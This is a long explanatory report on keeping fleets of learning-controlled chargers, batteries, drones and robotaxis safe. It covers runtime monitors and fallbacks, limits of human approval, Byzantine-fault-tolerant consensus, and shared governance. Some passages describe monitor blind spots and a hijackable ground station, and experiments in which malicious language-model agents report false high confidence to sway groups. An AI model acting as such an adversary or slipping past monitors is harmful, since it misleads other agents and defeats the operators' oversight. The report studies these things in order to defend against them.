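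A test result, like a safety case, can stop being valid after the next update. Companies that rent a language model over the internet may not control when the version changes, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a supplier's update can change how an agent acts on the same task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the two June 2026 benchmarks.

With monthly updates and one price fall a day, each version of the chargers' software goes through about 30 price falls. If none causes a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the probability of failure per price fall, which is 1,000 times the required limit of one in 10,000. Engineers can combine the records of several versions only if they can argue that the updates did not affect the relevant behaviour, which is easy when an update changes only the text on the charger's screen but hard when it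 changes the charger's timing.

Agents that keep learning are even harder to assess because there is no fixed version to test. Engineers can freeze the agents between updates and test each new set of decision rules before releasing it, but the agents then adapt more slowly.

Evidence can also become outdated when the agents stay the same but their surroundings change. If another company installs 50,000 batteries that respond to the same price, the chargers' clean record was set under conditions that no longer hold. Some behaviour does carry over. Wang and colleagues trained their agents on a network with eight transformers, then moved them to networks with 16 and 32 without retraining. At most 0.75% of voltages were out of range, and at least 99.99% of cars were ready. But the researchers knew this only because they tested again, and the larger networks contained more chargers of the same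 kind, not unfamiliar agents.

Simulation is most valuable as a test that engineers can repeat after every change. They can keep a library of past failures and difficult operating periods, run each new version of the system through it, and add simulated devices from other companies. Passing shows that the old faults have not come back, but it cannot rule out new ones.

Engineers can then run the new version in shadow mode, which Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues recommend before learned grid controllers are used more widely. The new software receives live data and records what it would do, while the old software keeps control of the chargers. If an update had given every charger the same delay, the records would show 250,000 starts planned for the same second, without the chargers carrying them out. Shadow mode would therefore not show how other equipment would react to those starts.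 That kind of reaction caused the second wave of disconnections in Virginia.

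## Monitors and fallbacks during operation

Testing misses some faults, including those that appear only when other equipment reacts to the fleet. Engineers therefore add runtime assurance, which monitors a system in operation and switches to a simpler safe controller when the system nears a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a practical complement to testing and proof when a learned system cannot be completely verified.

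### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
- The monitor measures the state of the system and may also check the advanced controller's next command.
- The switching rule determines when the advanced controller loses control.
- The fallback controller has only one job, to keep the system safe, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.

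The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. According to *Certified Control* (2021), engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe, and then have the system switch to the fallback at the region's boundary. This boundary differs from the safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

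Simplex would help with the chargers' monthly software updates, which kept invalidating their safety case. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again each time the advanced controller changes. This holds only if updates cannot alter the monitor or the fallback, and Simplex protects only the limits that the monitor checks. For example, a monitor for battery temperature would not detect that an update had given every charger the same delay.

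Engineers may be unable to map the recovery region of a complicated system in advance. The monitor can then simulate what the fallback would do from the present state, and switch to it before the simulated result becomes unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers avoided collisions, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

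### How early a battery must hand over

Suppose a home battery must never exceed 60 °C, and its fallback simply stops it from charging or discharging. The switching temperature has to allow for everything that can happen before the battery stops heating up:

switching temperature = limit − r × (d + s) − h − e

- r is the fastest rate of heating, 2 °C per minute.
- d is the longest detection delay, 1 minute. The monitor takes a reading every 30 seconds and waits for two high readings in a row, so that one faulty reading cannot stop the battery.
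- s is the time needed to switch controllers, 15 seconds or 0.25 minutes.
- h is the further rise after the battery stops, 1.5 °C, as heat spreads from its core.
- e is the largest sensor error, 1 °C.

The switching temperature is therefore 60 − 2 × 1.25 − 1.5 − 1 = 55 °C. In the worst case, the sensor reads 1 °C too low and the battery passes the threshold just after a reading.

| Time | Event | True temperature |
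|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The sensor would show 55 °C, but the monitor has just taken a reading | 56 °C |
| 30 s | First high reading | 57 °C |
| 60 s | Second high reading; the monitor orders the switch | 58 °C |
| 75 s | The fallback stops the battery | 58.5 °C |
| Later | The remaining heat spreads | 60 °C |

If the engineers had set the switching temperature at 60 °C, the battery could have reached 65 °C. If the monitor took a reading only every two minutes, detection could take four minutes and the engineers would have to lower the switching temperature to 49 °C. The fallback would then interrupt the battery much more often in summer.

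The calculation holds only if the battery heats no faster than assumed. If a failed fan lets the battery heat at 4 °C per minute, it can reach 62.5 °C even with the 55 °C threshold. Engineers therefore have to include faults when they estimate the fastest possible change.

They also need a rule for handing control back. If the advanced controller resumed at 54.9 °C, the battery might soon reach 55 °C again and the two controllers would keep swapping. A lower return temperature, such as 45 °C, prevents this.

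### Agents that share a limit

A battery can measure its own temperature, but the load on its street cable also depends on its neighbours. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) addresses this kind of dependence by giving each agent its own Simplex system, which uses the agent's state and those of its neighbours. When two agents share a limit, such as a minimum distance between them, each takes responsibility for half of the correction without having to negotiate.

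Mehmood and colleagues proved that the whole group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every agent follows the scheme. They also simulated a flock of 15 robots. Without Simplex, robots repeatedly came too close to each other before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. With Simplex, none came too close, the flock settled at around 18 seconds, and the robots spent an average of 2.47% of the time under fallback control. In another simulation, four inverters on a microgrid kept their voltages within limits, but the simulation lasted only two seconds.

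The proof assumes that agents are identical, have accurate information about their neighbours and all update at the same moment, though Mehmood and colleagues say engineers could relax the last assumption. More importantly for infrastructure, it covers only limits on single agents or pairs, not a cap on the total demand of 250,000 chargers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a way to handle wider limits by deriving each component's switching rule from assume-guarantee contracts, though the contracts must again cover the interaction that causes the danger.

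Late messages force monitors to act further below the limit. Suppose ten chargers share a 50-kilowatt cable and can together raise its load by 0.5 kilowatts per second. If a report of the total load arrives 10 seconds late, the true load may be 5 kilowatts higher, so the monitors must treat a reported 45 kilowatts as a possible 50. If reports stop, the uncertainty grows to 30 kilowatts within a minute.

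Each monitor needs a rule for missing reports, such as switching to the fallback after 20 seconds without one. This rule protects the street when one link fails. But if the mobile network fails across a region, the same rule switches every charger there to its fallback at nearly the same moment.

### When every device falls back at once

The grid loses at most 5 kilowatts when one overheating battery stops supplying power. On the hottest evening of the year, all 100,000 batteries might have been under heavy load for hours and reach their switching temperature within a few minutes of each other. If they all stop, the grid loses 500 megawatts when it most needs the power. The combined loss may cause a blackout even though every monitor and fallback has worked correctly.

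A gentler fallback could reduce each battery's power to zero at a constant rate over five minutes. Even if all the batteries switched at once, the grid would lose 100 megawatts per minute instead of 500 megawatts almost immediately. But the batteries would keep heating up during those five minutes. If heating falls in proportion to power, they would gain another 5 °C, so the switching temperature would have to fall from 55 to 50 °C. An engineer who considered only one battery would have no reason to accept that loss of performance, because the gentler fallback is needed only when many batteries might switch together.

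Engineers call this graceful degradation: a system reduces its performance in stages instead of stopping. It also suits chargers that lose contact with their neighbours. Each of the ten on the street could fall back to 4.5 kilowatts, for a total of 45, which is safe even if the chargers exchange no messages. This would cut demand on a fully loaded street by 5 kilowatts, whereas stopping every charger would cut all 50. The rule would need revision once the street had more than 11 chargers.

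The right fallback also depends on the type of agent and where it is. A parked car can be safe, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, for example in a circle. Landing is a sensible response to a fault in most places, but not above a river. In July 2023, after a technical fault at a 500-drone light show in Melbourne, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* reports that almost 350 were lost in the water.

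### Local, shared and supervisory monitors

No monitor in a decentralised system has complete and current information, so engineers have to decide what each one should watch.

| Monitor | Information | A fault it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, inside one device | Its own sensors | An overheating battery | Little information about other devices |
| Shared among neighbours | Messages from the same street | An overloaded cable | Late, missing or false messages |
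| Supervisory | Summaries from the whole fleet | Thousands of chargers starting in the same second | Slow; one mistake can affect every device |

The local monitor should be able to protect its device without help from other monitors, because communications may fail when protection is most needed. It can also measure the frequency at its own socket, which reflects the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid. But if every device reacts to the same frequency threshold, they will all react at once, which was the problem with Germany's solar inverters.

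A supervisory monitor is the only one of the three that could easily detect a fleet-wide pattern. Engineers can keep it from becoming a central controller by restricting it to raising alarms and tightening limits, and by ensuring that the devices can keep operating safely without it.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, proposes combining all three for fleets of drones. At the "micro" level, each drone detects its own anomalies and has fail-safe modes. At the "meso" level, a more capable drone combines reports from those nearby, or the drones decide together. A ground station at the "macro" level has final authority over the other two levels. The system rates problems from A, such as a minor sensor calibration error, to D, such as a cyber-attack on the swarm's whole control system. A drone that detects a D-rated problem contacts the ground station directly.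 The proposal also describes a second flight controller that constantly checks the main one and can take over.

TII reports no test results for this design. It suggests that better safeguards could have reduced the losses in Melbourne, but it does not reconstruct the incident or simulate how its own system would have responded. The design also uses machine learning to detect anomalies, which might catch problems that fixed rules miss. But Simplex is strong largely because engineers can verify its monitor, and a learned monitor may be as hard to verify as the controller it checks. The ground station also has final authority, so an intruder who gained control of it could command the whole fleet.

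### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many vehicles use the same fallback. Nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker and wait for confirmation that it is safe to proceed. Each car drives itself, but the fleet is not fully decentralised because Waymo can send instructions to all of it.

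According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet.

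A small excess of requests to remote operators is enough to create a long queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can handle 70 requests a minute. If 80 arrive each minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a car joining the queue then will wait more than four minutes. Requests are spread out on an ordinary day because cars run into difficulty largely independently, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

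The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) recorded 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to the company's hotline, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stanford CIS pointed out that some cars were blocking each other, so staff who dealt with each car separately might struggle to clear the gridlock.

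Stopping to request remote help is a reasonable fallback for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed. It failed during the San Francisco power outage because the cars all depended on the same remote staff and streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile phone networks. A fallback that relies on a remote worker may therefore lose its connection when the car needs it.

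Waymo has since added a form of supervisory monitor. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the planned software change three days after the power cut. In March, a Waymo director told city officials that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that the company could not tell officials how many people it had added.

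These changes address the cause of the queue, but they also remove a human check in unusual conditions. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car should not treat those as four-way stops. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions. A regional message could also be wrong, which would mislead every car in the area.

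Other emergencies could strand the cars in different ways. Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the Fourth of July holiday (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake.

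### Whether a person should approve each action

Waymo's confirmation checks were a form of human approval, which many people see as the natural safeguard for AI. CISA and its partner agencies advise infrastructure owners to limit active AI control of OT "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and limits on response time. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions and recommend failsafes that return control to traditional automation or to people.

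ARIA's programme instead aims for mathematical guarantees strong enough for AI to work in fields that now require human oversight at every step. Ammann lists balancing the energy grid among the possible uses. With such guarantees, AI could act faster and over larger areas than a human team. Nobody has yet produced one for a large fleet on a real grid.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. The agencies recommend limiting unsupervised control, not banning it, and their advice is about the AI that owners can install now. Ammann would remove step-by-step oversight only where strong guarantees had replaced it. The agencies and Ammann disagree about whether anything short of a person's approval can be good enough, which depends partly on how much time a person would have to decide.

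Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice warned the pilot, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio. At the third shout, an automatic system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

Some events on the grid are even faster. A person can press a button within a second of an expected signal, but approving a command also requires noticing the request, understanding the situation and judging the proposed response. If that takes 30 seconds, only some of these cases would leave enough time for a person to approve an action.

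| Event | Time scale | Could a person approve each response? |
|---|---|---|
| A voltage dip in Virginia, 2024 | At most 66 milliseconds | No |
| First to third dip, when data centres disconnected | 16 seconds | No |
| Delay before the second wave of disconnections, 2026 | About a minute | Only if already watching and prepared |
| PJM's recovery of the balance in 2026 | Nine minutes | Yes, for a few major decisions |
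| Review of the next day's planned outages in California | Overnight | Yes |

The number of decisions also limits human review. If each of 100,000 homes produced one charging plan a night and an operator spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take 833 hours. This would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of them would soon be approving plans without thinking. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually.

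Human approval is therefore not an available safeguard for fast events, but this does not make unsupervised AI safe. Protective equipment has long disconnected faulty lines without human approval, and engineers accept this because its rules are simple enough to check. A verified fallback could protect the grid from a learned controller in the same way, and would fit the agencies' advice to return to traditional automation. Where no such fallback exists, it is sounder to follow their advice to keep a person in control, which may mean not using the learned controller for fast decisions at all. Even Ammann's plan includes monitoring during operation, to check whether events still fit the mathematical model behind the guarantee.

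People are more useful for slower, less frequent decisions. They can set the fleet's limits, approve software releases and decide when to end a fallback. If 250,000 stopped chargers all restart together, they add 1,750 megawatts of demand at once. An operator who restarts them in 60 equal groups, one each minute, adds about 29 megawatts at a time and can halt the restart if the frequency begins to fall.

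## Tolerating faulty and compromised members

A monitor can stop a battery that overheats, but a device can also do harm while staying within its own limits. A charger with a drifting sensor or hacked software may send its neighbours false readings that they act on. Engineers cannot expect 100,000 devices to work properly all the time, so they have to design the fleet to keep operating when some do not.

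### Measuring resilience

A measure of resilience has to reflect both how much service a disturbance interrupts and how long recovery takes. *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid* (2022) uses the share of normal service that a system delivers over a period:

R = ∫ P(t) dt / (P₀ × T)

where P(t) is performance at time t, P₀ is normal performance, T is the length of the period, and the integral runs from 0 to T. For a power system, P is typically the power that reaches customers.

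Suppose the home batteries are supplying 500 megawatts during a two-hour evening peak when a fault spreads through the fleet. Output falls steadily to 300 megawatts over 10 minutes, stays there for 30 minutes and climbs back over 20 minutes. The loss is the area between normal and actual output:

½ × 10 × 200 + 30 × 200 + ½ × 20 × 200 = 9,000 megawatt-minutes

That is 150 megawatt-hours out of a normal 1,000, so R is 0.85. Engineers call this shape a resilience trapezoid. An older model, the resilience triangle, assumes that performance drops instantly and starts to recover immediately. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this is often untrue of infrastructure.

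R can hide important differences. A second fleet that lost its entire output for 18 minutes would get the same score.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss of output | 200 MW | 500 MW |
| Speed of the fall | 20 MW per minute | Immediate |
| Time at the lowest level | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Energy lost | 150 MWh | 150 MWh |
| R over two hours | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The second fleet is more dangerous because the grid has to replace 500 megawatts immediately. R also depends on the period chosen. Over four hours, the first fleet would score 0.925 for the same fault. A resilience requirement should therefore state the period and set a separate limit on the largest loss.

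Some measures also depend on where an analyst marks the start and end of each stage. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained machine-learning models to mark the stages automatically. Their data came from 457 simulated runs of wireless networks in which one, two or three of the four base stations or access points stopped working for 20 or 40 seconds. The best models estimated overall resilience with an average error below 1% for these networks and between 1.65% and 9.56% for a simulated airport in bad weather. Network performance returned to normal only after each fault had ended, so the data cannot show how a network would cope with a permanent loss.

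### Averaging with neighbours

Chargers that respond to grid frequency may use a common estimate of it, because each sensor has small errors. They can compute one without a central computer if each charger repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If every charger follows this rule and the network connects them all, their values converge. Engineers call this agreement consensus.

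One false report can spoil it. Suppose a charger reads 50.00 hertz and its four neighbours report 49.99, 50.01, 50.02 and 53.00. The average is

(50.00 + 49.99 + 50.01 + 50.02 + 53.00) / 5 = 50.604

A home battery that follows the response rule described earlier, extended to charge when frequency is high, would start charging at its full 5 kilowatts, though the accurate readings call for about a quarter of a kilowatt.

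Repeating the process makes the error worse. If all five devices exchange values and the faulty one keeps reporting 53.00, the other four hold 50.604 after one round, about 52.68 after ten and eventually 53.00. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out that a single member can bring a whole group to any value by never changing its own.

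### Trimming the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues studied a remedy called the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm. Engineers first choose F, the number of misbehaving members that they want to tolerate. In each round, every working member then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
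3. It discards the F lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it always keeps.

With F set to 1, the charger in the example discards 53.00 and 49.99, then averages the remaining values of 50.00, 50.01 and 50.02 to get 50.01. It does not have to work out which neighbour is faulty.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that if no more than F members misbehave, the working members' values stay within the range of their initial values. A faulty member can still influence the result by reporting a plausible value, but only within that range.

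Trimming also removes accurate reports, such as the 49.99. This hardly matters for frequency, which is nearly the same across a grid. But voltage varies from street to street, so a charger at the end of a long cable might be the only one to measure a dangerously low voltage, and its neighbours would discard that reading.

### Which networks are robust enough

Devices can stay within a safe range without ever reaching agreement, because agreement also depends on which devices exchange messages. Suppose two streets have four chargers each, and every charger exchanges values with the other three on its street and with one partner on the other street. The chargers on one street all start with an estimate of 50.00 hertz, and those on the other start with 50.04. With F set to 1, each charger discards its partner's value as an extreme, so no charger ever changes its estimate, even though every device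 is working.

Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, use this kind of network to show that the usual measure of connection is misleading. Cutting the network in two would require removing four of the eight chargers, yet no single charger gets enough information from the other street. Under their stricter measure, a network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The two-street network is only 1-robust.

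For W-MSR, LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the working members are certain to agree if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups, at least one of these statements is true:

- Every member of one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group.
- Across the two groups, at least F + 1 members each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

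The second statement ensures that the well-connected members cannot all be faulty. The theorem assumes that at most F members of the whole network misbehave, and that each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. Five chargers that all exchange values meet the condition for F = 1. In a large fleet, it is more realistic to assume at most F faulty devices in each charger's neighbourhood, and a (2F + 1)-robust network is then enough.

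The mathematics is unusually secure because Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues checked the main theorem by computer and corrected some imprecise steps and wording in the original (*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, 2022).

It is hard to determine how robust a fleet's network is. Zhang and colleagues proved that this problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so engineers would do better to design a robust network than to test an existing one. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to get the greatest possible robustness from the fewest links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) found that networks need fewer links if members can relay values from beyond their immediate neighbours.

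Engineers also have to estimate F in advance, which *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) lists as a practical weakness of W-MSR. False values get through if the estimate is too low, and members may discard so many values that they never agree if it is too high.

### Agreeing on a decision

Averaging does not suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether all the chargers on a street should stop. Faulty members can also send different messages to different neighbours, a case the main W-MSR theorem does not cover. Engineers call this behaviour Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

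Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that three members cannot tolerate even one such fault. Suppose charger A tells B to stop, but C tells B that A's message was to continue. Either C is misreporting the message or A sent two different ones, and B cannot tell which. If B always obeys A, it does the right thing when C is faulty. But C has to follow the same rule, so when A is faulty, B stops and C continues.

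A fourth charger solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A sent, and each follows the majority. If A is faulty, the other three compare the same set of messages and reach the same decision. If D is faulty, B and C each have two accurate messages against one false one.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f arbitrary faults. A fleet of 100,000 could in principle tolerate 33,333. The method that achieves this in the 1982 paper relies on several assumptions:

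- Every message arrives unaltered.
- The receiver knows who sent it.
- The receiver can tell when a message is missing, which requires a maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree.
- Every member can send messages directly to every other.

These assumptions do not hold in real networks. Lamport and colleagues point out that a failed communication line must count as one of the f faults. Where members rely on others to pass on messages, reliable communication requires 2f + 1 separate paths between any two members, so that accurate copies outnumber false ones (*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, 2022).

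The method can also require as many as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages for n members with f faults. That is 6 messages for four members with one fault and 3,024 for ten members with three. Members can combine some messages, but this kind of procedure still suits the chargers on one street better than an entire fleet.

### Identity, signatures and reputation

These are all limits on the number of faulty members, so they fail if one intruder can pose as ten neighbours. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* therefore proposes that drones authenticate every contact, even within their own swarm. Authentication ties each report to one registered device, provided a reliable body issues the identities.

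A digital signature proves that nobody has altered a message on the way. If A signs its instructions, C can no longer misreport them, and if A sends two different instructions, B and C can compare the signatures and see that A is faulty. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures, the working members can agree no matter how many others are faulty.

Neither defence shows that a report is true. A charger with a drifting sensor can attach a valid signature to a reading of 53.00 hertz, and an intruder who controls a charger can often use its signature. As Lamport and colleagues note, agreement only ensures that everyone uses the same input, and that input may be meaningless. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz's laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. The remedy is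 to compare a report with another measurement. Each charger can do this for frequency with its own sensor, but it cannot directly check a neighbour's claim that a car must be ready by six.

A reputation score sets how much weight a member's reports get, based on its past behaviour. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) simulated six drones, one of which had a degraded motor. Each drone normally averaged its neighbours' speeds and directions, so the fault pulled the whole team off course. Giving less weight to distrusted drones kept the team much closer to its path. When 50 volunteers watched recordings of one task, their average trust rating rose from 1.94 to 3.83 out of 5.

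The weights came from human judgements, which may not identify the right device. In the same task, 51% of participants identified the part of the team containing the fault, but only 11% directly identified the failed drone. A score based on such judgements could penalise the failed drone's healthy neighbours.

Low weight also offers less protection than exclusion. If the charger in the frequency example gives the 53.00 report a tenth of the normal weight, its average is still 50.078 hertz. Over many rounds, a constant false report with any fixed weight above zero will eventually draw the whole group to it. An intruder can also make a device behave well until it has a good reputation.

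Scores are weaker still if members supply their own. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that groups of language-model agents could keep consensus on school maths questions when six of seven members were malicious. This does not refute the 3f + 1 bound, because an agent can work out a maths answer for itself, whereas B could not independently find out what A had told C.

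Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) retested that paper's method, which relies on the confidence that agents report in their own answers, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always reported full confidence. They compared the earlier method with their own, modelled on W-MSR, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards the worst. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy when all seven agents could exchange messages.

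| | Before exchanging answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, self-reported confidence | 81% | 50% |
| Maths, receivers do the scoring | 81% | 78% |
| Common sense, self-reported confidence | 85% | 17% |
| Common sense, receivers do the scoring | 83% | 82% |

Scoring by the receiver prevented most of the damage. The weak agents improved, but the strong ones did no better than they had alone. The test used only 100 maths problems and 30 common-sense questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

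### Failures with a shared cause

The bounds limit how many members can be faulty at once, and engineers often justify the limit by assuming that members fail independently. Suppose a protective controller fails in 1% of emergencies, and a substation has three copies, any one of which is enough. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01³ = 0.000001

or once in a million emergencies. Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a cause common to all three, such as a faulty update. The probability becomes

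0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A fourth copy would barely change the result, whereas halving the share of common failures would halve the risk. To get the risk down to two in a million with three copies, the engineers would have to ensure that only one failure in 10,000 had a common cause.

Trimming is just as vulnerable. If two of the charger's four neighbours have the same faulty software, the reports might be 49.99, 50.01, 53.00 and 53.00. Discarding the lowest report and one of the highest leaves an average of 51.003 hertz, not much better than the plain average of 51.2. A manufacturer that supplied 40% of the fleet could make all 40,000 of its devices faulty with one update, more than the 33,333 that the classical bound allows.

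A subtler weakness is that agents running the same language model may make the same mistake and score it highly when they check each other. All the strong agents in the maths test by Lee and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

Diversity among devices helps where it removes a shared cause of failure. For W-MSR, engineers could arrange the message network so that no charger has more than F neighbours with the same software, although this would be difficult on a street where most people bought the same model. Releasing updates in stages also limits how many devices can fail together. But different brands may contain the same chip or depend on the same mobile network. Germany's solar inverters came from several manufacturers but shared a dangerous threshold because the technical rules required it.

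### Whether decentralisation brings resilience

Ding and Pournaras's argument that local control can survive partial failures is convincing for scattered faults. If 100 of the 100,000 batteries fail throughout a two-hour event, R is 0.999. If a central controller fails for 30 minutes and every battery stops, R is 0.75, and a decentralised fleet avoids that loss. However, R is also 0.75 if a shared update stops every battery for 30 minutes, which decentralisation does not prevent. A centrally controlled fleet could also avoid much of the loss from a controller failure if each battery fell back on the local frequency rule when the controller stopped responding.

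Recent experiments show that exchanging information can spread a fault. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the strong agents that relied on self-reported confidence would have done far better without messages. The other group was equally decentralised but used receiver-side scoring, which made the difference.

More members can make agreement harder, too. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could settle on one of the numbers they had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Of 600 runs in which every agent was honest, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. Adding between one and four disruptive agents to a group of eight honest ones made agreement even less common. Most failures were stalls, and few were agreements on a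 wrong value.

Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models. In runs without disruptive agents, the larger model succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. More capable models may do better. Merely warning the larger model that disruptive agents might be present reduced its success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Infrastructure designers can avoid the problem by letting language models propose values and using a conventional, proven algorithm to agree on one.

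The base-station failures that Strzoda and colleagues simulated did not test decentralised control. A fair test of the claim would put a central and a decentralised design through the same faults, and none of these experiments did so. For the charger fleet, engineers could disable devices at random, cut the links between streets, and then make every device from one manufacturer report a false frequency. They would record R and the greatest loss of output for both designs. The decentralised fleet should do well when the failures are random. The false reports would be a much harder test, because they could exceed F in thousands of neighbourhoods at once.

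## Who answers for a system with many owners

A fair comparison of central and decentralised designs would need every manufacturer, aggregator and network company to take part, and none of them can order the others to do so. The same difficulty affects most methods of assurance. Engineers need a program's code to prove something about it, all the agents in one place to test them together, and authority over the agents to stop them. In a fleet with many owners, nobody has all three for every agent.

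A sound precaution can fail when several companies apply it without coordinating. Trying each software update on 1,000 chargers first kept the worst-case rise in demand to about 197 megawatts in a minute, just within the limit of 200. Suppose the 250,000 chargers come from two manufacturers, and each tries an update on 1,000 of its own on the same night. If both updates contain the same faulty timing component, 2,000 chargers start together and demand rises by about 203 megawatts. Both manufacturers followed the procedure, but neither knew about the other's trial.

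### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government to help work out who can act in such cases. They sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
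- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, which they negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents deal with others whose owners they may not know, and no central authority sets the rules.

Each tier has the failure modes of the previous tier and adds new ones, while any one organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself.

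The framework covers agents built on language models, and Reid and colleagues do not claim that it applies to other kinds of agent. Extending it to chargers is reasonable for failures that depend on who controls what, but less so for failures caused by ambiguous written messages.

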